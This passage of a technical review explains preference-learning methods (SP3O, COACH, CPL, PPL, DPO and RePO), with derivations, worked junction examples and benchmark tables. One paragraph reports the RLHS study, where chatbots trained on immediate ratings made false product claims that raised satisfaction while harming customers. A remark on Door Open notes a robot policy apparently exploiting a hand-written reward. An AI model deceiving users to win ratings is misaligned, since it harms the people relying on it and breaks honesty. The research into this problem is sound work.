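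SP3O trains the policy without a reward model. In each round, the current policy produces recordings, software cuts them into clips and pairs them, and several evaluators compare each pair. The inverse of the logistic formula converts the share who prefer a clip into a score difference. If 73% prefer A, the difference is 1. This does not work with a single evaluator, because the share would be 0% or 100%, which implies an infinite difference. The update then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to the difference, but limits how far the policy can change at once. The clips need not start in the same state.

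Assmus and colleagues prove that, while the policy being trained is still the one that made the clips, this update points in the same direction as one based on complete runs. They also bound the error in estimating a policy's value from N steps of footage. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

[1 / (1 − γ)] · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

The first term grows with clip length, because the same footage yields fewer clips. The second term shrinks, because a longer clip leaves the evaluator less to imagine, but it shrinks slowly. With γ at 0.99, about 96% of the evaluator's error remains after a 5-step clip and 61% after a 50-step clip. An evaluator who imagines a skilled driver beyond J1 when the driver is clumsy is off by 20, and about 12 of that would remain in the bound even after 50 steps of footage.

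#### Results with simulated evaluators

The experiments used three simulated robot tasks and no human labels. Software computed the preferences from the true reward and drew 50 random answers for each pair. Assmus and colleagues tested clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps against three methods that compare whole runs: Online DPO, which collects new preferences as it trains; P3O, which SP3O generalises; and ZPG, which tries out small random changes to the policy. They trained every method for 100 updates and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

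| Task | As runs get longer, SP3O | The other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Improves | Online DPO improves, P3O stays level, ZPG gets worse |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Stays level | P3O stays level, Online DPO and ZPG get worse |
| Swimmer | Improves | All three get worse |

On the longest runs, at least one clip length beat every rival in all three tasks. A further test on HalfCheetah, with 4,000 repetitions, confirmed the trade-off in clip length. The best clip length grew as the amount of footage increased from one sixteenth to twice the original.

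The researchers gave SP3O the same number of steps on screen as Online DPO and P3O. To value what came after a clip, though, its simulated evaluator used the reward that the robot actually went on to collect in that run. An answer about a 5-step clip therefore contained information about many steps off screen, which a person would have to predict.

A second experiment used SP3O to train GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. The clips were single sentences, and a sentence won if Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored it at least 0.05 lower than the other on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given amount of change to the original model, SP3O produced less toxic text than Online DPO and did about as well as P3O. As the generated passages grew from 64 to 128 and then 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while Online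 DPO and P3O took longer. This supports comparing short pieces of text, but it doesn't test the continuation policy, because the classifier scored each sentence without regard to what would follow.

### Feedback on a learner that is still improving

The idea that people judge a learner against its own current behaviour is older than either model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples. After every step the worker moved a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

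The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved as described, either walking through the green cells, taking a safe detour or taking the best route. In the third round every dog took the safe detour, so all the workers rated the same first step.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

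People praised a dog for taking the detour if it had behaved badly before, and punished the other dogs for taking it. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage, Q − V, with both values computed for the learner's current policy. A clumsy driver who usually turns towards J2 has a V of 10 at the crossroads, so a turn towards J1 has an advantage of −10. If the driver becomes skilled but still usually turns towards J2, the same turn has an advantage of +10. Praise for a good action also fades as the learner adopts it, because V rises towards Q. The dog data fit this only partly. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is 0, yet people gave it −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared the dog's route with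 the best route as well as with its past behaviour.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's feedback f directly into the update of the policy's parameters θ:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size and π(a | s) is the probability of the action just taken. Praise makes the action more likely and scolding less likely. If f equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would help. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as independent of the current policy, learned the simpler behaviours but kept forgetting them. In one case the trainer had rewarded the robot many times for staying still, then rewarded it just once when it did so again. TAMER treated the smaller total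 as a lower score for staying still, so the robot drove away.

A test with one trainer who knew the algorithm is weak evidence that it suits ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) kept the same update but had to allow just over a second for reaction time instead of 0.2 seconds. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn poor behaviour even from advantage feedback, the kind it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges with advantage feedback and two other kinds.

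### What people must know, and what they imagine

The models place very different demands on the person answering.

| Model | Who acts next | What the person must know | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Nobody | The rewards on screen | Tie |
| Regret | The optimal policy | The best possible decisions and where they lead | J1 |
| Bootstrapped return | Whoever the person imagines | Only their own forecast, right or wrong | Either |
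| SP3O | The behaviour policy | Roughly how well that policy will do | J1 if it is skilled, J2 if clumsy |
| COACH | The learner's current policy | How an action compares with its usual behaviour | As for SP3O, for single actions |

Although the bootstrapped return requires less of the person, the learner has to estimate a second function from the same answers. SP3O avoids the second estimate, but it needs new answers throughout training, so Assmus and colleagues recommend it only where feedback is easy to get.

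None of this establishes which continuation people have in mind. Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' observation that reward models trained with partial return tend to anticipate later rewards. This suggests that viewers look ahead, but it doesn't show what policy they expect the agent to follow. Knox and colleagues found that the optimal value of the last state helped to predict people's choices, but they did not test its value under a weaker policy. The dog study is the most direct evidence because it varied the learner's past behaviour and held the rated step fixed. But its workers rated single actions, and could have been rewarding improvement without imagining any future. MacGlashan and colleagues left open how people picture a learner's policy and how accurate that picture is.

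Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest with comparisons of clips, although they left the bootstrapped return to future work. In the delivery game, asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved their answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. In a version with tunnels that send the van to a random exit, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people think about where the van ends up. They expected this to move answers towards the change in expected return, but that shift was not significant, while a shift towards regret was. These results are tentative, with nine or ten people per question, and no wording told people who would drive the van afterwards. An experiment could easily do that by showing all participants the J1 and J2 clips and telling half the participants that a beginner takes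 over.

The behaviour on screen can also change what people expect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating if the customer rates the chatbot before the television arrives. The false claim raises V in the bootstrapped return without improving what the customer will receive. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes one set of beliefs for both clips.

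Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on judgements made straight after the conversation and found that satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. When they instead simulated the purchase and its result before collecting the judgement, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Showing evaluators this continuation leaves them much less to imagine. A language model played the customer and supplied the training labels, but a separate study with human users also favoured the chatbots trained this way. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses later events to judge earlier actions, by letting the reward for a step depend on the next few steps. But it uses only steps within the clip, so it does not model what the viewer expects to happen afterwards.

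## Recording which policy produced each trajectory

SP3O collects new answers throughout training to cope with viewers who expect the driver on screen to stay in control. But a developer may also want to use an archive of answers about many earlier versions of a program. Cho and colleagues propose labelling each segment with the behaviour policy that produced it. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), modifies an earlier one that ignores this information.

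### Fitting a policy without a reward

Knox and colleagues found regret slow to learn from because V* and Q* change whenever the reward estimate changes. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove both values from the calculation. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), relies on maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which pays a policy a bonus for being unpredictable. Each step is worth

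r(s, a) − α log π(a | s)

The less probable the action was, the larger the bonus. The multiplier α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. (It has nothing to do with the step size in COACH.) The best policy under this rule never commits fully to one action, but takes better actions more often:

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

Here A* is the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, with the bonuses included in both values. Taking logarithms gives

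A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

So the optimal policy's probabilities determine the regret of every action. CPL uses this to score a clip by the sum of α log π(a | s) over its steps, where π is the policy network being trained. It puts that score into the logistic choice model and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. The network that best predicts people's answers is then the policy, so no reward model is needed.

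Suppose the rewards at the crossroads are divided by 10, so that J1 is worth 2 to a skilled driver and J2 is worth 1, and α is 1. The optimal policy then turns towards J1 with probability 0.73 and towards J2 with 0.27. The optimal advantages are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.31 and −1.31. They differ by 1, so the model predicts that a person who judges by optimal advantage will prefer the J1 clip 73% of the time. In this example, the fitted policy's probability of turning towards J1 equals the share of answers that favour J1. The better action has an advantage of −0.31 instead of 0 because the optimal policy sometimes turns the other way.

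CPL also avoids the problem with added constants that kept the robot going back and forth forever. Action probabilities must add up to 1, so a network cannot raise every advantage in a state by 1.5. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited answers from a person who chooses by optimal advantage.

With limited answers, the method does little to determine the probabilities of actions nobody has compared. Suppose a state has three actions, and people have compared only the first two and liked them equally. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which would mostly take the action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's score by a number λ below 1, usually 0.5. The loss then falls when the policy gives more probability to actions in the data,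 which favours the first policy.

CPL trains only a policy, which saves a lot of computation. The main alternative, P-IQL, learns a reward from preferences and then trains a policy on it with Implicit Q-Learning, which needs more networks to estimate values. On tasks with camera images, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours, while P-IQL used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours. Direct Preference Optimization is the special case of CPL in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

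Hejna and colleagues also ran a small test with human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 preferences, so they first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label more pairs. CPL scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, compared with 88.6 for P-IQL, but only 48.3 on one walking dataset, compared with 71.6. The person who labelled the walking data was following rules planned in advance, so Hejna and colleagues suspect that this person did not judge by regret.

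### What pooling does to the answers

Hejna and colleagues present CPL's ability to learn from clips made by any policy as an advantage. Whether this is safe depends on how the person expects each clip to continue. Suppose they expect the same driver to keep driving. Their answers favour J1 with probability 0.73 for the skilled driver and 0.27 for the clumsy one. If the two sets of answers are mixed equally, with no record of which driver each concerns, the probability is 0.5, and CPL fits a policy that chooses between the junctions at random. Collecting more answers in the same proportions only makes the learner more certain of this result. If four fifths of the answers concern the clumsy driver, as they might in an archive filled mostly early in training, the probability falls to 0.36. The fitted policy then usually turns towards J2, although J1 is worth twice as much to a driver who can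 handle the road.

Cho and colleagues use a similar example to explain likelihood mismatch. The learner may infer that the road beyond J1 is unpredictable, or that the person answers almost at random. Both explanations are wrong, because a single reward function fits the answers once the learner accounts for who was driving.

### Adding the behaviour policy to regret

PPL changes the definition of regret so that the behaviour policy π acts after each step:

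regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

Knox and colleagues, and later CPL, measure regret as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which assumes that the optimal policy acts after a. This differs from V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), which assumes that π keeps acting, by Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a), the expected return lost by following π instead of the optimal policy after a. Hejna and colleagues treat regret and optimal advantage as interchangeable, but Cho and colleagues object that they are interchangeable only when the optimal policy produced the clip.

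The new definition seems to bring back the old difficulty, because computing Q^π normally requires a reward function. Cho and colleagues show that the cost can be worked out from the two policies alone, using a measure of how much they differ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

with the sum running over all actions. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If a clumsy driver tosses a coin between two turnings and the optimal policy takes the first with probability 0.9, the divergence is 0.51. If the optimal policy takes the first with probability 0.99, it rises to 1.61, because the clumsy driver now spends half the time on an action that the optimal policy almost never takes. The order matters: swapping p and q in the first case gives 0.37.

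#### The Policy Deviation Theorem

The theorem states that, with maximum entropy bonuses included,

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) = α · E[ Σ γ^l · D_KL(π(· | s_l) ‖ π*(· | s_l)) ]

The sum starts at l = 1, the first state after the action, and E is the average over the futures that follow when the behaviour policy π chooses all later actions. Each term measures how far π's choices at a later state are from the optimal policy's. The discounted total, multiplied by α, is the value lost.

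A single step shows why this works. Suppose π chooses one action in state s and the optimal policy then takes over. The expected value, including the bonus, is the average under π of

Q*(s, a) − α log π(a | s)

The formula for the optimal policy gives Q*(s, a) = V*(s) + α log π*(a | s). Substituting this in gives V*(s) minus the average of α log [π(a | s) / π*(a | s)], which equals V*(s) − α · D_KL(π ‖ π*). Following π instead of π* for one step therefore lowers the value by α times the divergence in that state. Continuing to follow π adds a loss of this form at every later state visited. Cho and colleagues prove the general result by showing that Q^π is the only solution of an equation linking it to Q*.

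The theorem also removes an ambiguity about rewards. Many reward functions share the same optimal policy, and Cho and colleagues show that all of them have the form

r(s, a) = α log π*(a | s) + b(s) − γ · E[b(s′)]

where b can be any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Choosing a different b changes V*(s) and Q^π(s, a) by the same amount, so it cancels out of the regret. Writing D̄ for the expected sum in the theorem,

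−regret(s, a) = α · [log π*(a | s) − D̄(π ‖ π*; s, a)]

The first term is CPL's score and the second is a penalty for what the behaviour policy would do next.

At the junctions, the clumsy driver loses 2 beyond J1 and nothing beyond J2, so with α = 1 the penalties are 2 and 0. The optimal policy's log-probabilities favour J1 by 1. The skilled driver's clips have no penalties, so the score difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.73. For the clumsy driver's clips, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1 and the predicted probability is 0.27. The same optimal policy explains both sets of answers, so the learner no longer has to attribute the conflict to chance.

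#### From the theorem to a training loss

During training, the network π_θ stands in for the unknown optimal policy. If π⁺ produced the preferred clip and π⁻ the rejected one, the difference between their scores is

α · Σ [log π_θ(a⁺ | s⁺) − log π_θ(a⁻ | s⁻) − D̄(π⁺ ‖ π_θ) + D̄(π⁻ ‖ π_θ)]

CPL makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely and those in the rejected clip less likely. The last two terms, which Cho and colleagues call contrastive KL regularization, also pull the network towards the policy that produced the preferred clip and away from the one that produced the rejected clip.

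An exact calculation would require new recordings that start from every step of every clip and continue to the end of the task. Cho and colleagues take several shortcuts. They look only L steps ahead, replace the discounted sum with a plain average, and reuse the rest of the clip as their one sample of what the policy does next:

D̄(π⁺ ‖ π_θ) ≈ (1/L) · Σ log [π⁺(a_{t+l} | s_{t+l}) / π_θ(a_{t+l} | s_{t+l})]

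with l running from 1 to L. A true KL divergence averages this logarithm over every action the policy might have taken, while the approximation uses only the action it did take. (An appendix gives a version that keeps the full divergence at each state in the clip.) With L = 0 there is no look-ahead, the penalty disappears, and PPL reduces to CPL.

Reusing the clip takes little computation, but it leaves out what happens after the clip ends. Both junction clips stop before the road where the clumsy driver would go wrong. The approximation therefore has no steps for calculating the penalty of 2, and it predicts the same answer for both drivers. In longer clips, it can detect bad driving already on screen, but not what a viewer would have to imagine happening next.

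The pull towards π⁺ can also lead to mediocre behaviour. Cho and colleagues prove that using negative regret as the reward on the preferred clips and maximising it with the entropy bonus amounts to imitating the policies that produced those clips. They guarantee convergence to the optimal policy only if those policies were optimal, which they concede is rarely true in practice. To improve further, developers have to record new policies and collect new answers.

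### Tests on a simulated robot arm

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. The homogeneous data came from partly trained policies that succeed about half the time. The heterogeneous data also included recordings from weaker policies that succeed about 20% of the time. Each clip lasted 64 steps. Software compared the clips, with no human participants. In the dense version it compared every pair, and in the sparse version each clip appeared in only one comparison.

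The results below are success rates, in percent, on the heterogeneous sparse data. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, simply imitates the preferred clips.

| Task | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 12.2 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 83.8 |
| Button Press | 63.7 | 71.0 | 50.8 | 83.5 |
| Door Open | 17.8 | 44.1 | 18.5 | 34.3 |
| Drawer Open | 38.7 | 47.5 | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| Plate Slide | 70.7 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
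| Sweep Into | 60.7 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

PPL beats CPL on every task, by almost 66 points on Bin Picking. Against P-IQL, it clearly wins on three tasks and loses on Door Open, and is about level on the other two. PPL uses about 6.3% of P-IQL's parameters. Each figure is the highest point of a learning curve averaged over four seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers), so the comparison assumes a developer knows when to stop training.

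Cho and colleagues attribute the Door Open result to a flaw in the task. PPL earned the highest total reward there but opened the door less often, which suggests that the hand-written reward can be exploited. The simulated answers depend on that reward, so PPL may have learned the behaviour preferred in those answers and still failed at the task.

Averaging over the six tasks gives a clearer picture of how much the mixture of policies matters.

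| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL beats CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and P-IQL in 14. Its average lead over CPL is 17 points on the homogeneous dense data and 21 on the homogeneous sparse data. When the data also comes from a second policy, the leads grow to 23 and 26 points. Most of the improvement over CPL is therefore present even when all the data comes from one policy.

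#### Guessing the label

Old recordings often don't include the policy's probabilities, so Cho and colleagues use a pseudo-label, treating the behaviour policy as if it were certain to take exactly the actions in the clip. This version did only slightly worse than PPL with real labels on homogeneous data, but substantially worse on heterogeneous data.

The second result is the best evidence in the paper that real labels are useful, but the first fits poorly with the likelihood-mismatch explanation. A pseudo-label contains only the actions in the clip, which CPL also uses, so it adds no information about the behaviour policy. The pseudo-label formula adds the average log-probability of the next L actions to the score at each step. If the sum stops where the clip stops, the first action counts once and every action after the first L counts twice. The pseudo-label version is therefore close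 to CPL with a doubled temperature, yet on homogeneous data it keeps most of PPL's lead.

#### Learning while collecting answers

A program that is still training can record its own action probabilities, so labelling takes little extra work. Cho and colleagues tested this setting on five of the tasks. Each comparison paired a clip from the newest policy with one from a policy chosen at random from the last 25. They compared PPL with PEBBLE, which learns a reward from preferences and lets the robot explore before the first query. PPL started from scratch, used 8.8% as many parameters, and reached similar success rates.

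This shows that PPL can work as a small and fairly simple online method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The experiment did not include CPL or pseudo-labels, and the look-ahead test compared L = 5, 10 and 20 but not L = 0. The researchers also found that online learning was quite sensitive to which clips they compared.

### When a label is worth having

The argument for PPL depends on the person's answer changing with the behaviour policy. The junctions show what happens if the answer stays the same. Each entry is the probability of preferring J1.

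| What the person expects after the clip | Skilled driver's clips | Clumsy driver's clips | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver on screen continues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| A skilled driver takes over | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A clumsy driver takes over | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Pooling clips from different drivers does harm only in the first row. Someone in the second row judges each clip by its optimal continuation, as CPL assumes, so their answers don't depend on who drove. Pooling therefore creates no likelihood mismatch, and CPL learns the right policy without labels for who drove each clip. Someone in the third row misleads CPL, but such labels don't help because that person's expectation doesn't depend on the driver.

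PPL makes the opposite mistake with a person from the second row. It predicts that the clumsy driver's clips will lead the person to favour J2, but the answers favour J1 just as strongly as before. To fit both sets of answers, PPL would have to assign clumsy driving no greater penalty beyond J1 than beyond J2, when the true penalty is 2 beyond J1 and zero beyond J2. Using the label in the wrong setting can thus lead a program to treat bad driving as harmless.

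#### How the simulated answers were made

The row for the MetaWorld experiments depends on how the software chose between clips. In the main text, Cho and colleagues write that they used "estimated regret", which could mean either definition. In their appendices, they write that they kept the label-generation method of Hejna and colleagues, and they refer to the same procedure for the online experiment. According to their own appendix, Hejna and colleagues score each clip by the deterministic regret formula with its sign reversed and discounting added. They estimate V* with a separate policy trained to succeed every time. The formula does not include the behaviour policy, so the simulated person belongs in the second row and assumes that an expert takes over.

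In principle, these labels therefore favour CPL over PPL, because CPL's convergence proof assumes a person who judges in exactly this way. The formula also relies on a deterministic environment, and Hejna and colleagues modified MetaWorld to make the goal visible and remove randomness from the reward. The experiments thus have no environmental randomness that a learner could mistake for a bad policy. PPL's success on these tasks cannot show that it corrects likelihood mismatch, because the labels contain no mismatch of the kind the theory describes.

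#### Why PPL might have won anyway

Cho and colleagues also compared PPL with their own rerun of CPL on the original dense and sparse data of Hejna and colleagues, and the two methods performed about equally. Averaged over the six tasks, PPL succeeded 65.0% of the time on the dense data and 63.1% on the sparse data, compared with 64.0% and 61.9% for CPL. The original data also came from single suboptimal policies, so the number of policies cannot explain PPL's large lead on the new homogeneous data.

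CPL did unusually badly on the new data. In the conference version of their paper, Hejna and colleagues report that it beat SFT on every task when the robot received numerical readings instead of images, and P-IQL on 11 of 12 combinations of task and dataset. On the regenerated data, SFT beats CPL on average in all four datasets, and P-IQL beats it in 23 of 24 combinations. Something in the new set-up suits CPL poorly, and several things changed at once:

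- Cho and colleagues kept the part of each recording after the robot succeeded, while the original code cut it off.
- They did not retrain the value estimator on the recordings before using it to choose between clips. They acknowledge that this may have made the answers noisier.
- Their settings list no dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, except when they reproduced the original CPL results. Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped every method.

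All methods learned from the same answers, so the comparison is fair in that sense. PPL may simply cope better with noisy answers or long stretches of successful behaviour. That would be useful, but it is different from being able to tell a poor policy from an unpredictable environment.

Real labels may also help on heterogeneous data for other reasons. The researchers added random noise to the robot's actions while recording. A real label may give the learner information about what the policy tended to do before the noise, while a pseudo-label treats each noisy action as intended. That information could help regardless of what the person expects to happen after the clip. An estimator that was not trained on the weaker policies' recordings may also be inaccurate in the states those policies reach, and its errors would then depend on which policy made the clip.

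A direct test would use two simulated people, one who judges by V*(s) − Q^π(s, a) and one who judges by V*(s) − Q*(s, a). PPL should beat CPL with the first person's answers, and match it or do worse with the second's. Both comparisons could use the same recordings, network and settings, and each could be run with real labels, pseudo-labels and no labels. Some clips would have to stop before the difference between the policies becomes visible, because the single-rollout approximation is weakest there.

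A policy label has a further limitation when people give the answers, because only the learner receives it. Someone who sees 64 steps of a robot arm may not be able to tell whether its policy succeeds half the time or a fifth of the time. If they imagine the same average robot continuing in both cases, the label describes a policy they never had in mind. A designer using PPL with people could show them several earlier attempts by the same policy and tell them it will stay in control, which would make them more likely to judge the policy recorded in the label.

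## The same gap in language model training

Adding a word to a text always has the same result, so a learner cannot mistake a model's poor choices for effects of its environment. The other half of the problem remains, because the replies in a preference dataset often come from models other than the one in training. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 63,000 pairs of replies, all of which came from other models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Developers use such data because generating and judging new replies throughout training is expensive.

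This could cause two problems. A rater's answer might depend on who wrote the replies, as a viewer's does when they expect a clumsy driver to stay at the wheel. Or the answer might be sound but concern replies that the model in training would never write. The first problem is plausible for a mathematical solution that stops halfway, because the rater has to guess whether the writer will finish it correctly. It is much less plausible for finished replies, which leave nothing to guess and make up nearly all the data in this area.

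### What DPO assumes about the writer

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the usual goal of language model training, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy π_ref. The reference policy is normally the model as it was before preference training. For a prompt x and a reply y, the policy π should maximise

average of r(x, y) − α · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The multiplier α sets the price of moving away. (Most papers call it β, but it is not the rationality coefficient, which DPO leaves at 1.) The best policy raises the probability of each reply according to its reward:

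π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = α log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x)

Two replies to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when the logistic choice model subtracts one reward from the other. DPO puts the network in training, π_θ, in place of π* and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. With σ for the logistic function, y⁺ for the preferred reply and y⁻ for the rejected one, each pair adds

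−log σ( α log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − α log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

For example, suppose the reference policy writes reply A with probability 0.2 and reply B with probability 0.4, A has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and α is 1. The best policy writes A with probability 0.405 and B with probability 0.298. B started out twice as likely as A, but the loss depends only on the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. The logarithm of this ratio is 0.70 for A and −0.30 for B. These differ by 1, so the model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time.

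This derivation works no matter who wrote the two replies. The reference policy and the reward function together determine the best policy, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes, so it does not depend on the source of the data. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) lists needing no samples from the policy being trained as one of DPO's advantages. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) treats the source as a separate choice, and considers both a fixed dataset and pairs drawn from a distribution that can change with the current policy.

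The source still matters in practice because the loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset. A network that cannot fit every pair, or is trained on too few, will be most accurate on the kind of reply the original writers produced. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the loss can also fall while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other replies, which people may never have compared.

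#### Two accounts that disagree

Two papers with Taehyun Cho as a lead author nevertheless attribute different assumptions to DPO about what generated the data. Cho and colleagues state that their method, PPL, recovers DPO if the reference policy generated the data. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Cho and colleagues, states that DPO treats the data as coming from the policy being learned.

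The papers define the best policy differently. PPL rewards a policy for being unpredictable and has no reference policy of its own. A reference policy can enter only through PPL's penalty for what the writer does next. PPL's single-sample shortcut estimates this penalty as log(π_data/π_θ), where π_data is the behaviour policy. If π_data is the reference policy π_ref, subtracting the penalty adds the same log-ratio that DPO uses, log π_θ − log π_ref. But PPL's score also contains log π_θ for each action, so for most of a long reply its total per word is 2 log π_θ − log π_ref.

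Kim and colleagues start from the penalty for departing from the reference policy, as DPO does. Their formula consists of DPO's score and a second penalty, for the writer's later mistakes. This second penalty is zero when the writer is the optimal policy. Since the network being trained stands in for the optimal policy, they describe DPO, which omits this penalty, as assuming that the learned policy wrote the data.

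The two accounts conflict if the reference policy wrote every reply. DPO is then correct according to the first account, but according to the second it omits a penalty that is zero only if the reference policy was already optimal. The second account follows more exactly from its own formula. But both apply only if people judge by regret with the writer still in control. If a rater judges finished text on its merits, DPO needs neither assumption.

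### Adding regret to DPO

Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), the method that Kim and colleagues propose, adapts PPL to text. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by what the writer could have done instead. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a is the next piece of text. Regret again assumes that the behaviour policy continues:

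regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q^data(s, a) = −α · ( log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] − D̄(π_data ‖ π*; s, a) )

As in PPL, D̄ is the expected discounted sum of the differences between the two policies at later steps. Summing the first term over a whole reply gives DPO's score, so RePO is DPO plus a correction for the writer.

Kim and colleagues estimate it with PPL's shortcut, using the rest of the reply as a single sample. For token t in a reply of T tokens, the estimated negative regret is

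α · ( log [π_θ(a_t) / π_ref(a_t)] + (1/(T−t)) · Σ log [π_θ(a_{t+l}) / π_data(a_{t+l})] )

with l running from 1 to T − t, and each probability conditional on the text before that token. The last token has no second term.

The paper is inconsistent about the sign of S. In the implementation section, S is the positive regret, with a minus sign in front of α. In the preference model, a higher S makes a reply more likely to win, so combining the two definitions would train a model to prefer mistakes. The training loss in the appendix correctly uses negative regret.

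When the writer's probabilities are unknown, the variant RePO_det uses PPL's pseudo-labels, which set π_data to 1 for every token, so log π_data is 0.

#### What the label changes in the loss

RePO and RePO_det differ only in the term containing log π_data. This term is fixed for any given pair, because the writer's probabilities do not change as the network trains. Since it sits inside the logistic function, it changes how strongly a pair affects the network but not the direction of the effect, so both versions make the same tokens more or less likely. With the term, a pair has more influence if the writer of the preferred reply was confident, and less if the writer of the rejected reply was.

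Both versions also differ from DPO in how they weight tokens, regardless of who wrote the text. Each token counts once for itself and again in the look-ahead of every earlier token. In a reply of 100 tokens, log π_θ has a weight of 1 for the first token, about 1.7 for the fiftieth and about 6.2 for the last. This could matter in mathematics, where the answer comes at the end.

If two models write the same solution word for word, RePO assigns more regret to the copy from the more confident model, even though an answer checker gives both copies the same verdict.

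### How RePO performed

Kim and colleagues tested RePO on chat and mathematics, mainly with two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models. They compared it with DPO and four other methods. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains on replies marked individually as good or bad, weights losses and gains differently, and uses no information about the writer.

No person supplied any of the training labels. The conference abstract of *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* mentions "human-annotated preference datasets", but the paper's appendix describes two other sources:

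- For chat, four Qwen models each answered 16,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-5-mini scored every reply from 1 to 5 for following instructions, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the best average became the preferred one, and a random choice from the other three became the rejected one.
- For mathematics, a single Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each training problem in GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). Software compared the final answers with the known ones and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The appendix gives a total of 63,000 pairs and the main text 69,000.

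#### Chat

Language models also judged the chat results, GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the trained model's reply and a standard one, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long replies. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | AlpacaEval 2, 4B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B |
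|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 32.9 | 23.4 | 44.5 |
| RePO_det | 35.0 | 51.7 | 26.6 | 59.9 |
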